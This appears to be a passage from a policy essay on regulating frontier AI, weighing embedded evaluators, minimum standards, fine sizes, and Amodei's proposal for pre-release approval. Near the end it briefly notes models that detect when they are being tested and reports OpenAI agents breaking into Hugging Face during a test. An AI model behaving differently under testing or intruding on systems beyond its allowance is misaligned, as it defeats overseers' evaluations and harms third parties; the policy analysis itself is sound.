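Embedded evaluators are a private version of the same idea. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that outside experts work inside each developer, and committed Anthropic to letting them in. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator can watch a model do everyday work, where there are fewer signs of a test, and can see models that the company never releases. METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests how much this access can add.

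But a company can end the arrangement if it dislikes the evaluators' conclusions, and they can't order it to do anything. Someone who spends a year among the staff may also come to share their outlook. An evaluator who had a legal right of access and reported to a public body as well as to the company would be in a stronger position.

### Minimum standards and the power to stop

All the responses so far improve what people know, but none of them helps when a company accurately reports that it is doing something dangerous. A minimum standard does help, because it limits what the company may do regardless of what it publishes. The state laws on AI set hardly any minimum standards. They don't specify how well a developer must protect its model weights or what level of danger is unacceptable.

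According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to publish both minimum standards and more demanding ones. The final law has no such commission. Each verifier instead proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for designation, so two verifiers could correctly follow their own rules and still reach different conclusions about the same AI model.

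Somebody has to choose the minimum standard, and companies will then meet it as cheaply as they can. Equitable passed its solvency test by counting future profits and a doubtful reinsurance contract. For AI, standards are easier to write for precautions than for test scores. An inspector can check whether a test environment is cut off from the internet or whether monitoring is switched on, even if nobody agrees how capable the model is.

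A power to stop an activity is useful against a company that carries on when everyone can see the danger, as the Albert did. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. Stopping a model that many businesses use would disrupt their work, so officials will hesitate, and the company will know it. An order may also come too late, because nobody can retrieve copies of a model's weights once the developer has let people download them.

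Illinois has a much weaker version of this power. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement mainly covers the company's name, offices, owners and contacts. The Act doesn't let officials reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, on top of the unpaid fee.

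### What a $1 million penalty deters

The larger fines are modest too. Suppose a company finds that a test promised in its framework will delay a release by a month and cost it $10 million. If it skips the test, it faces a penalty of $1 million, the maximum in California and for a first violation in Illinois. If it has a one-in-five chance of having to pay, the expected penalty is $200,000, so it saves $9.8 million on average by breaking its promise.

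Better enforcement would not change this, because even a certain fine of $1 million would cost the company less than the delay. So would a fine of $3 million, the maximum in Illinois for later violations. With a one-in-five chance of being caught, a company would lose money by skipping the test only if the fine exceeded $50 million. A penalty based on turnover can be that large. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, a 3% penalty is $300 million, and a one-in-five chance of paying it has an expected cost of $60 million.

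The calculation leaves out other reasons to comply. A court might count several violations, though at the same odds the expected fine for ten would still be at most $2 million in California and $5.6 million in Illinois. Bad publicity could drive away customers or staff, and people the model later injured could use the skipped test as evidence in a lawsuit. Many managers obey the law without calculating anything. But a company under heavy pressure from competitors is the most likely to make the calculation, and such small fines would not stop it.

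### Amodei's proposal to block models

In June 2026 Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for something close to prior approval. According to Sellers's summary, the proposal was based on American aircraft regulation. Independent investigators would examine any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power before its release. They would assess its ability to attack computer systems, help with biological weapons and automate dangerous research, and whether people could keep it under control. If they found the risk unacceptable, the government could block the release or reverse it.

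The proposal went much further than President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which only encouraged companies to share their models with government auditors. The proposal would deal with the weakness of small fines, because a company that could not release a model without an audit would gain nothing by skipping one.

Much would depend on whether a model can go on sale when the investigators are unsure or late. An overworked agency will let dangerous models through if they can be sold unless the government objects, and will hold up safe ones if they have to wait for a decision, as new medicines do. Sellers's account describes a power to veto, which could work under either rule.

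Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, suspected that Anthropic wanted to "freeze the market" while it was ahead. Sellers adds that the proposed rules closely resemble what Anthropic already does, so they would cost it less than its rivals. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the tests, but the tests could still be useful. Any delay would also cost Anthropic money, because it sells its models.

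### The case against going further

Heavy rules protect established companies. The £20,000 deposit of 1870 probably kept out mutual insurers as well as frauds. If approval costs $5 million a model, a company with $10 billion in revenue will hardly notice, but one with $10 million would spend half its revenue on approval for a single model. Lawmakers can exempt small companies from the most expensive duties, as California and Illinois do. But a small company can still build a dangerous model, and an exemption based on size gives it no reason to be careful.

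Officials may also know less than the company they regulate. Massachusetts stopped small investors from buying Apple's first shares because its regulators misjudged the business. With AI, even the best-informed outsiders are often unsure. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data but could give only a wide range for the acceleration of Anthropic's research. An analyst can publish a range, but an official whose approval is required must either approve or refuse a model. She may refuse too often, because the public will blame her for a disaster but will never hear about a useful model she delayed.

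People may also trust an official seal that means very little. To prevent this, both of California's new laws call for a disclaimer on a state agency's website. The one under SB 813 will explain that the state does not endorse any AI system or model, and the one under AB 1405 that it does not endorse the registered auditors. But those auditors will also have to display their state registration number on all their advertisements for audits. Most people who see the number will not look up the disclaimer, and a developer could truthfully say that a state-registered auditor had examined its model even if the audit covered only its paperwork.

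Official certification may make other readers less careful. Investors who relied on bond ratings checked less themselves. A bank deciding whether to let an AI agent handle its payments might likewise stop asking questions once a verifier had approved the agent.

### When approval is the better choice

These are strong objections to approving every AI model, but they are weaker where a mistake could kill many people or be impossible to undo. Fines and lawsuits come after the harm, and they deter a company only if it could afford to pay for that harm. Weil points out that the worst AI disasters would cost far more than any developer is worth. Publication works earlier, but it does little for people who cannot refuse the product, such as the victims of an epidemic that a terrorist started with a model's help.

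Requiring approval is worth the cost only if the tests can distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. Suppose 20 models a year need approval and each delay costs $10 million, for a total of $200 million. One of the models has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. If the tests have a 90% chance of catching that model, approval prevents an expected $900 million of damage, far more than it costs. If the model can detect that it is being tested and the tests have only a 5% chance of catching it, approval prevents an expected $50 million of damage, a quarter of its cost.

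This favours requiring approval for a short list of dangers that testers can measure reasonably well, such as help with biological weapons, and relying on publication and audits for the rest. The case for approval is strongest when a developer plans to let anyone download its model, because officials could not recall it afterwards. Where the tests are poor, officials could still make approval depend on precautions they can inspect, such as the security of the model's weights.

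The timing of approval also matters. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and one of the models involved was not on sale. A rule that applied only to releases would have come too late to prevent the break-in. To cover that kind of accident, a company would need permission before giving a powerful new model access to the company's own computers. That would involve officials much more deeply in the business than Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests.
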